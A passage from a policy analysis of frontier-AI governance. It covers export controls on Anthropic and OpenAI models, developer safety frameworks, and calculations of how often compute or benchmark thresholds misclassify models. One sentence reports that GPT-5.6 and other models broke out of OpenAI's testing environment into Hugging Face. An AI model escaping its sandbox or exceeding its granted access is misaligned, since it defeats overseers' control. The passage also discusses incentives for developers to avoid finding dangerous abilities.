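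Even the cause of the order is disputed. Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes two other theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and the other is that the order grew out of a longer dispute with the Pentagon. In a letter to the Commerce Department, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). A month later, a senior Commerce official testified that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

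The department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Both models were available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The reversal does not show that the original order was a mistake. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording is equally consistent with a real danger that the new safeguards had reduced and one that never existed. The department also kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it defined no criteria for doing so, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster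 Than the Rules* points out.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released it only to a small group of partners, and twelve days later the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation, which mentions the request but no test result or threshold. It also quotes the June order, which states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.6 and other models broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own testing environment, so a longer delay to the public launch would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

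### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

The administration finished its framework around the end of July but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state of the art". An open model with the same dangerous abilities would therefore be a false negative, however well the government tested it.

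In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, which models the framework covers. On 30 October the government told a nonprofit that had sued for the documents that it would withhold all 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists a seven-page text of the framework among the withheld records. Outsiders may also have less evidence for judging models themselves. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the federal body that tests advanced models to stop publishing its findings on their capabilities.

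There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and detailed results might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold and whether each model reached it. Without those two facts, outsiders can't tell whether any model, restricted or not, was over the threshold.

### Why precautionary decisions are hard to score

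To call any of these decisions a false positive, we would need to know what result would have proved it wrong. For each decision, the table lists the result that comes closest to this.

| Decision | Stated reason | What would suggest a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold | later tests that put the model far below it |
| High for ChatGPT Agent | might "meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm | a trial large enough to rule out a meaningful benefit |
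| Restriction of Mythos Preview | a "leap" in finding and exploiting flaws | evidence that attackers would gain little over existing tools |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | risk of use by foreign military intelligence | evidence that the models added little to what such services already had |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | a government request | unknown, because no criterion is public |

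Several of these tests depend on undefined terms. If AI raised novices' success rate from 6% to 9%, people could disagree about whether that was meaningful help, and more data would not settle the question. The Opus 4 case is different. Anthropic's rule covers models that the company has not yet cleared, so Anthropic followed its policy correctly even if the model was harmless and therefore a false positive for the target capability.

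The absence of harm after a decision is weak evidence of whether the decision was right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the chance of a visible disaster within a year of release is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them. After a year without a disaster, the chance that the model had the ability falls to 27.8% without safeguards and 29.8% with them. Safeguards make it harder to discover that a model was wrongly judged dangerous, but when disasters are rare, releasing it without safeguards would provide little more evidence.

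The absence of harm is stronger evidence when the harm would be common. If a dangerous model released without safeguards had a 90% chance of causing visible harm within a year, a year without such harm would cut the 30% probability to about 4%. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is therefore better evidence about everyday cyberattacks than about rare catastrophes.

A precautionary decision can also be right even if the model proves harmless. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 10%, and most models just above that cutoff will be harmless. Judging such a developer fairly requires comparing its probabilities with outcomes over many decisions. OpenAI's phrase "definitive evidence" doesn't provide a probability to compare, because a company could lack definitive evidence when the chance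 is 5% or 80%.

Even if developers stated probabilities, checking whether they were accurate would take a long time. Suppose a developer gave each of its models a 20% chance of having the ability, and independent trials later showed whether each one did. If the 20% figure were right, three models in a row would lack the ability about half the time. The chance of an unbroken run without the ability would fall below 5% only at 14 models.

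This problem also makes past forecasts harder to judge. The forecast in AI Digest's survey looked too low after OpenAI raised its grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to High in 2025. OpenAI raised the grade as a precaution, so respondents underestimated the company's caution, but not necessarily how capable its models were.

### The case for judgment

A defender of these decisions could reply that relying on a single score would have served the developers worse. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the model was scoring near the maximum on many of the available benchmarks, but staff could also look at what it did, such as finding subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software. Harder benchmarks later confirmed the jump in its ability to exploit flaws. OpenAI could take account of ChatGPT Agent's access to a terminal even though the system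 scored no higher than o3.

Mythos Preview is good evidence for this view, but it is one case, and others could check the outcome because Anthropic's claim was about specific skills they could measure. The export controls also rested on judgment. Officials may have had classified evidence, which no benchmark would have captured, that justified treating Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5. Or they may have misread a minor finding, as Anthropic believes. The published record fits both explanations, so we can't use it to decide whether to trust the same officials' judgment about the next model.

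## How often would today's thresholds misclassify a model?

A rough calculation suggests that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP misclassifies about a third of the large models near it, and the American states' threshold of 10^26 about a quarter. Most of this misclassification occurs because algorithmic progress and growing training runs have changed what those amounts of compute mean since legislators chose them. Very little comes from miscounting compute. The available data on how much compute models use are poor, which limits the reliability of these estimates.

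### How many models exceed each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each threshold will cover. They used models released between 2017 and 2023 to model how releases are distributed by training compute, then projected that distribution to 2028 under several scenarios, which let them count the models above any threshold. They forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the median forecast is 81 models.

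The best count to compare with this comes from Epoch AI, which had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It listed another 22 that were probably below the threshold but that it could not rule out. If the count grows by a constant percentage from 33 to 165, it will rise 58% a year and reach about 66 at the end of 2026. The same calculation for the low and high ends of the forecast range gives about 54 and 86 at that date.

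The forecast cannot yet be checked closely because no comparable count for 2026 is available. It depends on releases speeding up. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-2025, large models appeared at about 14 a year, which would give only about 83 by the end of 2028. There is some sign of a speed-up in Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, which reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. The European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

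Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a rival forecast for 10^26 FLOP with an earlier date. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models are spread below it roughly as they have been since 2010. It forecasts about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one). It counts training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one.

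Epoch AI's August 2026 data include compute figures above 10^26 for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. That is far fewer than 30, but the data have no figures for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, so the true number is probably higher. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 is better evidence that the forecast was too high. If it was, forecasters overestimated leading models' compute use while underestimating benchmark scores for the same years. Faster algorithmic progress than they expected would explain both errors.

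### How reliable the entries are

Nearly all of the 33 entries are estimates. Epoch AI took one compute total, for Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement. It rates nine entries (including Inflection-2) as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. They are on the list because the model performed well and its developer had enough chips.

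Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 12 are also close to the threshold, between 1.0 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That range matters because Epoch AI estimated some of the totals from benchmark scores, and when it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the seven test estimates were false positives, which put models above 10^25 FLOP when they were actually below it. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

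Epoch AI's database, which holds the current figures, labels "Confident" entries as accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" entries to within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" entries to within a factor of 30. If these are 90% ranges, the standard deviations are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a "Likely" figure of 9.7 × 10^24, would then have a 49% chance of being above the EU's threshold. Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25 with the same label, would have a 47% chance of being below it.

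Revisions can be large too. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4 × 10^25 in the mid-2025 list to 3.8 × 10^26 in the August 2026 data. This sixfold increase moved the model, which had not itself changed, across the American threshold. Epoch AI no longer gives a figure for Claude Opus 4, which it had put at 1.5 × 10^26.

### Inputs for three rules

The following calculation is original and illustrative, not a published estimate. It compares the EU's threshold, the American states' threshold and a hypothetical rule that covers any model scoring at least 150 (GPT-5's score) on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

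Each rule needs a target capability. The EU's target moves with the most advanced models. For the American rule, the calculation assumes a fixed target, the ability that a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP had in September 2025, when California enacted its law. The score rule's target is also fixed, at the level of some dangerous ability, such as hacking, that a typical model scoring 150 has.

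The table gives a low, central and high value for each input. Compute errors are in orders of magnitude and score errors are in index points.

| Input | EU, 10^25 FLOP | US states, 10^26 FLOP | Score of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models near the threshold (f) | 30%, 50%, 65% per order of magnitude | 20%, 40%, 60% per order of magnitude | 4%, 6%, 8% per point |
| Measurement error (m) | 0.03, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.03, 0.1, 0.4 | 1, 2.5, 4 |
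| Scatter of capability (c) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Drift (b) | 0.3, 0.7, 1.3 (threshold too low) | 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 (threshold too high) | 0, 1, 4 (threshold too high) |

**Share near the threshold.** In a sample of 26 model versions from 2025 and 2026 in Epoch AI's data, 17 (65%) are within half an order of magnitude of 10^25 FLOP. Most of these are open models from China, whose developers publish enough to estimate their compute. Leading closed models probably use more compute, so the central value for this share is lower than 65%. The 40% share for 10^26 comes from the mid-2025 list, where 10 of the 25 models with a compute figure are within half an order of magnitude of that threshold. For the score rule, 20 of a sample of 32 models released in 2026 scored between 145 and 155, or about 6% of the sample per point.

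The low value for measurement error in compute assumes a developer with complete records, the central value assumes a planning estimate that is typically off by about a quarter, and the high value assumes that outsiders have to infer compute from benchmark scores. For the index, the 90% intervals are about nine points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. GPT-5 nano scored 139.8 in one version of the table and 140.9 in the August 2026 version, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 139.7 to 140.6. A threshold of 140 would have changed the status of both models.

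**Scatter of capability.** Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-72B came out two months apart in 2024 and both score about 129, but Llama used five times as much compute, and both compute figures are labelled "Confident". If a typical pair of equally capable models differs by that much, each model's scatter is about 0.5 orders of magnitude. GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart in 2025, suggest more scatter. GPT-5 scored about three points higher with less than a seventh of the compute, although both compute figures are speculative. For the score rule, the central value for scatter is four points, which equals about three and a half months of progress and is roughly GPT-5.5's lead over the cybersecurity trend. The high value is close to Claude Mythos Preview's lead of seven months.

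**Drift.** California's threshold is about 1.2 years old. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 1.9-fold, threefold or tenfold a year, the threshold is now too high by about 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The EU's threshold is now too low for its own target, because matching the most advanced models takes more than 10^25 FLOP (assumed here to be 2 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26). A threshold based on benchmark scores avoids most drift from algorithmic progress, but it can still become too high if better tools make models more dangerous after testing.

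### The calculation

The formulas for noise and bias given earlier need two changes here, because both are present at once and the drift is large. Measurement error and scatter combine into a single standard deviation, s = √(m² + c²). The average size of the errors in the direction of the drift, counting errors in the other direction as zero, is

G(b, s) = s × φ(b/s) + b × Φ(b/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ has the same meaning as before. Assume that models are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold, out to a distance of H = 1/(2f). Then

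share misclassified in the direction of the drift = f × [G(b, s) − G(b − H, c)]

share misclassified in the other direction = f × [G(−b, s) − G(−b − H, c)]

The last term in each formula removes errors that would reach past the end of the range, where there are no models.

For the American threshold with central inputs, s is √(0.1² + 0.5²), or 0.51, and H is 1.25. G(0.6, 0.51) is 0.63 and G(−0.65, 0.5) is 0.02, so the share of false negatives is 0.4 × 0.61, or 24%. For false positives, G(−0.6, 0.51) is 0.03 and the last term is almost zero, so the share is 0.4 × 0.03, or about 1%.

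The next table separates errors in reading the trigger measure, which affect about 0.8 × f × m of models, from errors that would remain even with a perfect reading.

| Rule | Misreads the trigger measure | Misses the target with a perfect reading | False positives, all errors | False negatives, all errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | 4% | 33% | 32% | 1% | 33% |
| US states, 10^26 FLOP | 3% | 25% | 1% | 24% | 25% |
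| Score of 150 | 12% | 19% | 8% | 14% | 23% |

As in the earlier example, the total misclassification rate is less than the sum of the two rates. For the compute rules, accounting for compute perfectly would lower the total by less than half a percentage point.

About 64% of the models above the EU's compute threshold would not match the leaders. Providers can contest the presumption that their model does, but each challenge takes up some of the AI Office's time. The American threshold errs in the other direction. It rarely covers a model needlessly, but about half of the models below it should be covered.

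If the target is a fixed ability, such as what GPT-4 could do in 2023, the EU's threshold would produce false negatives instead. All 20 models in the 2025–2026 sample with less than 10^25 FLOP score higher than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, would be a false negative by this standard. But the EU's rule is arguably right to leave it out if the concern is models at the frontier. It scored 149.7, almost nine points below GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, and that gap is seven or eight months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar lag for cyber capabilities, where the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the closed ones.

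The score rule does only slightly better overall than the American threshold, though its errors are more balanced. Errors in judging whether a model meets the trigger are three or four times as common under the score rule as under the compute rules, which offsets much of the advantage of measuring something closer to the target.

All these percentages apply to models fairly close to a threshold. Adding thousands of small models to the total would make each rule look much more accurate without changing how many models it misclassifies.

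### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the total share misclassified when one input takes its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input varied | EU, 10^25 FLOP (central 33%) | US states, 10^26 FLOP (central 25%) | Score of 150 (central 23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 23% to 46% | 19% to 41% | 22% to 29% |
| Share near the threshold | 22% to 37% | 13% to 33% | 15% to 29% |
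| Scatter of capability | 33% to 34% | 24% to 29% | 16% to 33% |
| Measurement error | 33% to 35% | 25% to 28% | 20% to 27% |

Drift matters most for both compute rules, followed by the share of models near the threshold. For the score rule, scatter matters most, followed by the share near the threshold, measurement error and drift. The total misclassification rates for the three rules are 10%, 7% and 7% with every input at its low value, and about 45%, 44% and 41% with every input at its high value.

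Scatter has little effect on the EU threshold's total error rate because the drift is already so large. More scatter turns some false positives into correct decisions, because a few models do better than their compute suggests, but it also creates false negatives. Raising scatter from its low value to its high one increases false negatives from almost none to 4% and reduces false positives from 34% to 30%.

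Drift is also the most uncertain input. It depends on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress for the American rule, and on how much compute the leading models use for the EU's rule, which developers mostly keep secret. The scatter for the score rule is almost as uncertain, since it relies on two models' results in one dangerous field.

### The American threshold and the models of 2026

With central inputs, about half of the models below 10^26 FLOP should have the target ability. Public information about 2026 suggests that the true share is higher, at least among well-known models. The three models that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP all came out in 2025 and scored 137.6 (GPT-4.5), 139.1 (Grok 3) and 147.1 (Grok 4). Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, scored 148.4 and 149.7 with less than 10^25 FLOP. Their lead over GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 exceeds the margin of error, though their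 lead over Grok 4 does not.

Anthropic's models are stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored between 155.6 and 158.3, well above all three. If Vladimir Nesov is right that they probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold missed them all.

The high value for drift fits this evidence better than the central one. It implies that about 82% of the models below the threshold have the target ability, which would make 41% of all models in the calculation false negatives. But this comparison favours strong models, because testers are more likely to run the benchmarks required for the index on a leading model than on an ordinary one of the same size. The three models above 10^26 may also be a poor guide to the target. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and Grok 4 may have used its compute inefficiently, so a typical 10^26 model in 2025 could have been more capable than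 any of them. In that case, the central estimate may be fairly close.

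## Which rule designs still work when the forecast is wrong?

Counting compute more carefully would barely reduce misclassification under today's thresholds, but legislators can design rules that reduce the damage from a wrong forecast. They can require tests before the heavy duties apply, start the duties early, let developers contest a classification, move the threshold, regulate companies instead of models, use several measures at once, or raise the duties gradually. All of these designs leave some errors in place, and most add new ones.

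### Testing in two stages

In a two-stage rule, a low compute threshold triggers only testing, and the test results determine which developers take on the expensive duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using compute this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Setting the threshold low helps catch models that are unusually capable for their compute, and testing exempts the developers of most harmless models from the expensive duties.

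Suppose developers release 100 large models, and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. The compute threshold misses 5% of the dangerous models, and the tests miss 10% of the dangerous models that take them. One dangerous model escapes testing, and the tests wrongly clear 1.9 of the other 19. The rule therefore misses 2.9 of the 20:

share missed = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10) = 14.5%

Suppose also that the compute threshold covers 60% of the 80 harmless models and that the tests wrongly flag 10% of the harmless models that take them.

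| Outcome | Compute threshold alone | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 2.9 |
| Harmless models with the full duties | 48 | 4.8 |
| Models tested | 0 | 67 |

If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the second stage reduces the loss from 57 units to about 31, where one unit is the harm from a false positive. The second stage is worth adding if testing a model costs less than about 0.4 units.

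Better tests would help more than a lower compute threshold. Halving the compute threshold's miss rate to 2.5% reduces the total miss rate to 12.3%, while halving the tests' miss rate to 5% reduces it to 9.8%.

The compute threshold's miss rate also rises over time. The central value in the earlier estimate has capability scattering by half an order of magnitude. With that scatter, a threshold that misses 5% of dangerous models has to be about 0.8 orders of magnitude below the compute of a typical dangerous model, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP if the typical model uses 10^26. If the compute needed for the ability then falls threefold in a year, the same threshold misses about 25% of dangerous models, and the two stages together miss 32%.

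OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses two stages, with cheap automated tests in place of the compute threshold. OpenAI first runs these tests on every covered model, with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. An internal advisory group can then ask for "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear it without further work, so it could miss a dangerous model that does badly on the automated tests.

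Making duties depend on test results also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, calls this incentive "quite perverse" because the public still relies on large developers to find out what their models can do. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy partly because reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

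A two-stage law removes part of this problem, because compute determines which developers must test. A developer could still test half-heartedly, so the law would need outside testers or minimum standards for elicitation. It would also have to keep testing cheap for small developers, because a low compute threshold covers more of them.

### Safety margins and early warnings

A safety margin triggers regulatory duties before a model reaches the dangerous level. It protects against noisy tests and progress between tests. AI companies have the most experience with margins, because their safety policies compare test results with capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve such policies.

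Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer". In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits it did not design its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

A fixed buffer also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain in effective compute. At that rate, a sixfold buffer in effective compute would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, an 81-fold gain in a year, the buffer would last about five months.

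The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July has no numerical buffer and does not name the tests that would show whether a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and any model it uses internally that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

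Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on an extrapolated trend. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its previous rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that growth in its capability index had risen either 1.9-fold or 4.3-fold, depending on which of two successive models was treated as the start of the change. The choice of starting point could therefore decide whether the rate counts as having doubled.

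A developer can act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, because it had already promised one for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

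OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal decision. It also requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its highest level, Critical, "or are forecasted to". A forecast can therefore trigger these safeguards just as a test result can, and a forecast that is too low delays them. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework containing these rules remains the basis of its approach.

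Google DeepMind organises its policy around Critical Capability Levels. Version 2.0 described "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that the company would set to flag when a model might be close to a critical level. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. In a post about the policy, Google DeepMind (2025) says it continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

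The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also leave a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing. Outside forecasters were about five years late on the virology test, so a company's estimate may also be far off. But the AI Office can compare estimates with what happens and learn which companies tend to forecast too late.

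Critics worry mainly that companies decide how large their own margins are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgment. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A law can set a minimum margin, but legislators would have to choose a number that Anthropic's own researchers could not establish with confidence.

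### Presumptions that developers can contest

A rule can treat the compute threshold as a presumption that better evidence can overturn. In the EU, a provider can contest its model's classification, and the European Commission can apply that classification to a model below the threshold.

The right to contest could be valuable because most of the EU rule's estimated errors are false positives. In the central estimate, the rule wrongly covers about 32 of every 100 models near the threshold, correctly covers 18 and misses one. If the providers of half the wrongly covered models contest, and the Commission accepts four in five of their cases, false positives fall to about 19. If the providers of a quarter of the correctly covered models also contest, and the Commission wrongly accepts one in ten of their cases, that adds about half a false negative. Total errors fall from 33 to about 21, but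 the Commission has to decide around 20 cases.

American states would gain more from a power to designate models. Their threshold misses an estimated 24 of every 100 models near it, so designating half of those would avoid 12 false negatives per 100. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, so the state cannot designate models below the threshold. In the EU, designation can correct very few errors if the target is the most advanced models. It would matter more if the Commission designated models that had one dangerous ability but were otherwise behind the frontier.

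Regulators can only designate models they know about. A developer that keeps a capable model for internal use may never attract their attention, and it has no reason to volunteer the evidence. When a provider contests a designation, regulators do receive evidence, but the provider chooses which results to submit.

Discretion also makes the law less predictable. ARI (2026) complains that the federal government is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on "unspecified criteria". A developer then can't tell before training whether its model will be affected, or show afterwards that the decision was a mistake. The EU also has discretion to designate models, but it publishes its criteria and lets a provider ask for a reassessment. This makes its decisions easier to predict and challenge, even though the criteria have no fixed weights.

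### Thresholds that move

Legislators can set a threshold relative to the largest training run so far, index it to algorithmic progress, or review it on a schedule. All three reduce drift, but the best choice depends on the target capability.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares fixed thresholds with a relative threshold that covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year. The relative threshold covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

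The relative threshold is stable because of how Kumar and Manning expect developers to divide up their compute. In their data for 2017 to 2023, the share of a year's training compute that went to models up to a given size was roughly proportional to that size, as a fraction of the largest model. If this pattern holds, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is

number covered ≈ ln(10) / L ≈ 2.3 / L

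where L is the largest run's share of all training compute. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so an error in forecasting its growth does not change the count. Market concentration matters a great deal, however. The rule would cover about 15 models if the largest run used 15% of the compute, about 5 if it used half, and 46 if it used only 5%.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run suits the EU's aim of covering the most advanced models, but it works much less well for a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons. If the largest run grows fourfold a year while the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls threefold, the ratio of the threshold to that compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. With a fixed compute threshold, the ratio would grow only threefold, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude.

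Developers also keep the size of their largest runs secret. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 rose sixfold between two versions of its data, and a similar revision to the estimate for the largest known run would raise a relative threshold by the same factor. A company's legal status could then change because of new information about a competitor. To avoid this, a regulator could collect compute totals confidentially and announce one threshold for the whole year.

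For a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If a law divides its threshold by three each year but the true rate of progress is tenfold, the threshold will be too high by about 0.5 orders of magnitude after a year, while a fixed threshold will be too high by 1. If the true rate is 1.9-fold, the indexed threshold will be too low by 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the fixed one too high by 0.3. Indexing at threefold is more accurate than keeping the threshold fixed whenever the true rate exceeds about 1.7-fold a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that the gain for language models doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year.

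An indexed threshold gives developers years of notice, but it covers smaller training runs each year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that fell by a factor of three each year would be about 10^24 FLOP after four years and might cover universities and start-ups. Covering them is appropriate only if their models have the dangerous ability, so each year there is more reason to add a second stage of testing.

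Lawmakers can schedule reviews without assuming a particular rate of progress. California's annual review can only recommend changes. The first is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's register of agency reports lists due dates up to 2039. The Legislature considered a faster procedure that would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed it to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

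The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, but the Act does not specify when it should. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, and calls the issue a test of how the Act balances adaptability with legal predictability. A fixed review date would help with both, because companies would know when the threshold might change. The law could also require the Commission to explain a decision to leave the threshold unchanged.

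Even a compute threshold kept perfectly up to date would misclassify many models. With the central values used earlier but no drift, the American threshold would misclassify about 16% of nearby models instead of 25%, and the EU's about 20% instead of 33%. The remaining errors come almost entirely from differences in ability between models with the same compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators will have enough technical expertise to keep a compute definition current.

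### Rules that apply to companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating the companies that build advanced AI. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Other versions could count only compute spending or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

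A company's budget is easier to forecast than a model's ability, and an error matters less when the budget is far from the threshold. A developer that spends $5 billion a year would have to understate its spending fivefold to escape a rule with a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to examine each one.

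A spending test also avoids several questions about how to count compute. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost compute count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, should the successor be covered too? Two states could answer these differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

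Once a company is covered, its duties can extend to risks that no threshold for single models would address, such as the theft of an important algorithm, an undetected saboteur on its staff, or hundreds of small models run together as one powerful system. The duties could also include regular reports on all the company's systems, so that officials wouldn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

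The United States already regulates much of finance and insurance by company, often with stricter rules for larger institutions. California's AI law combines the two approaches, applying a compute threshold to the model and a revenue test to the company for the heavier duties. Lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill. Revenue is a weaker indicator than spending, since a new company can spend heavily on training long before it sells much. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. It also warns that the rules will become harder to follow if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions.

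Companies might try to split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the courts could handle this, because banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious in such a small industry.

Company-based rules handle false negatives less well. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply by distilling a stronger one or using better algorithms, and a spending test would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be adequate once dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading developers. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, but say they have no very good answer to how the law should treat the many models behind the frontier. In October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in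 cyber ability, so a rule aimed only at the leading developers might give little more than half a year's warning of that danger.

Combining a company test with a compute test can help a rule cover the right companies. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb fine-tuning Alibaba's open Qwen model for customer service. If California counts the compute that Alibaba used, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. If it doesn't, companies could avoid the law by building on other developers' powerful models. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. Curl also thinks the state may need to count a parent model's compute when a developer distils it, although outsiders often can't trace that figure.

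### Several measures and fresh tests

A law can use several measures and cover a model that exceeds the threshold on any one of them. Suppose three tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But 27% of harmless models get flagged by at least one test, so this design makes sense mainly when missing a dangerous model is much worse than covering a harmless one.

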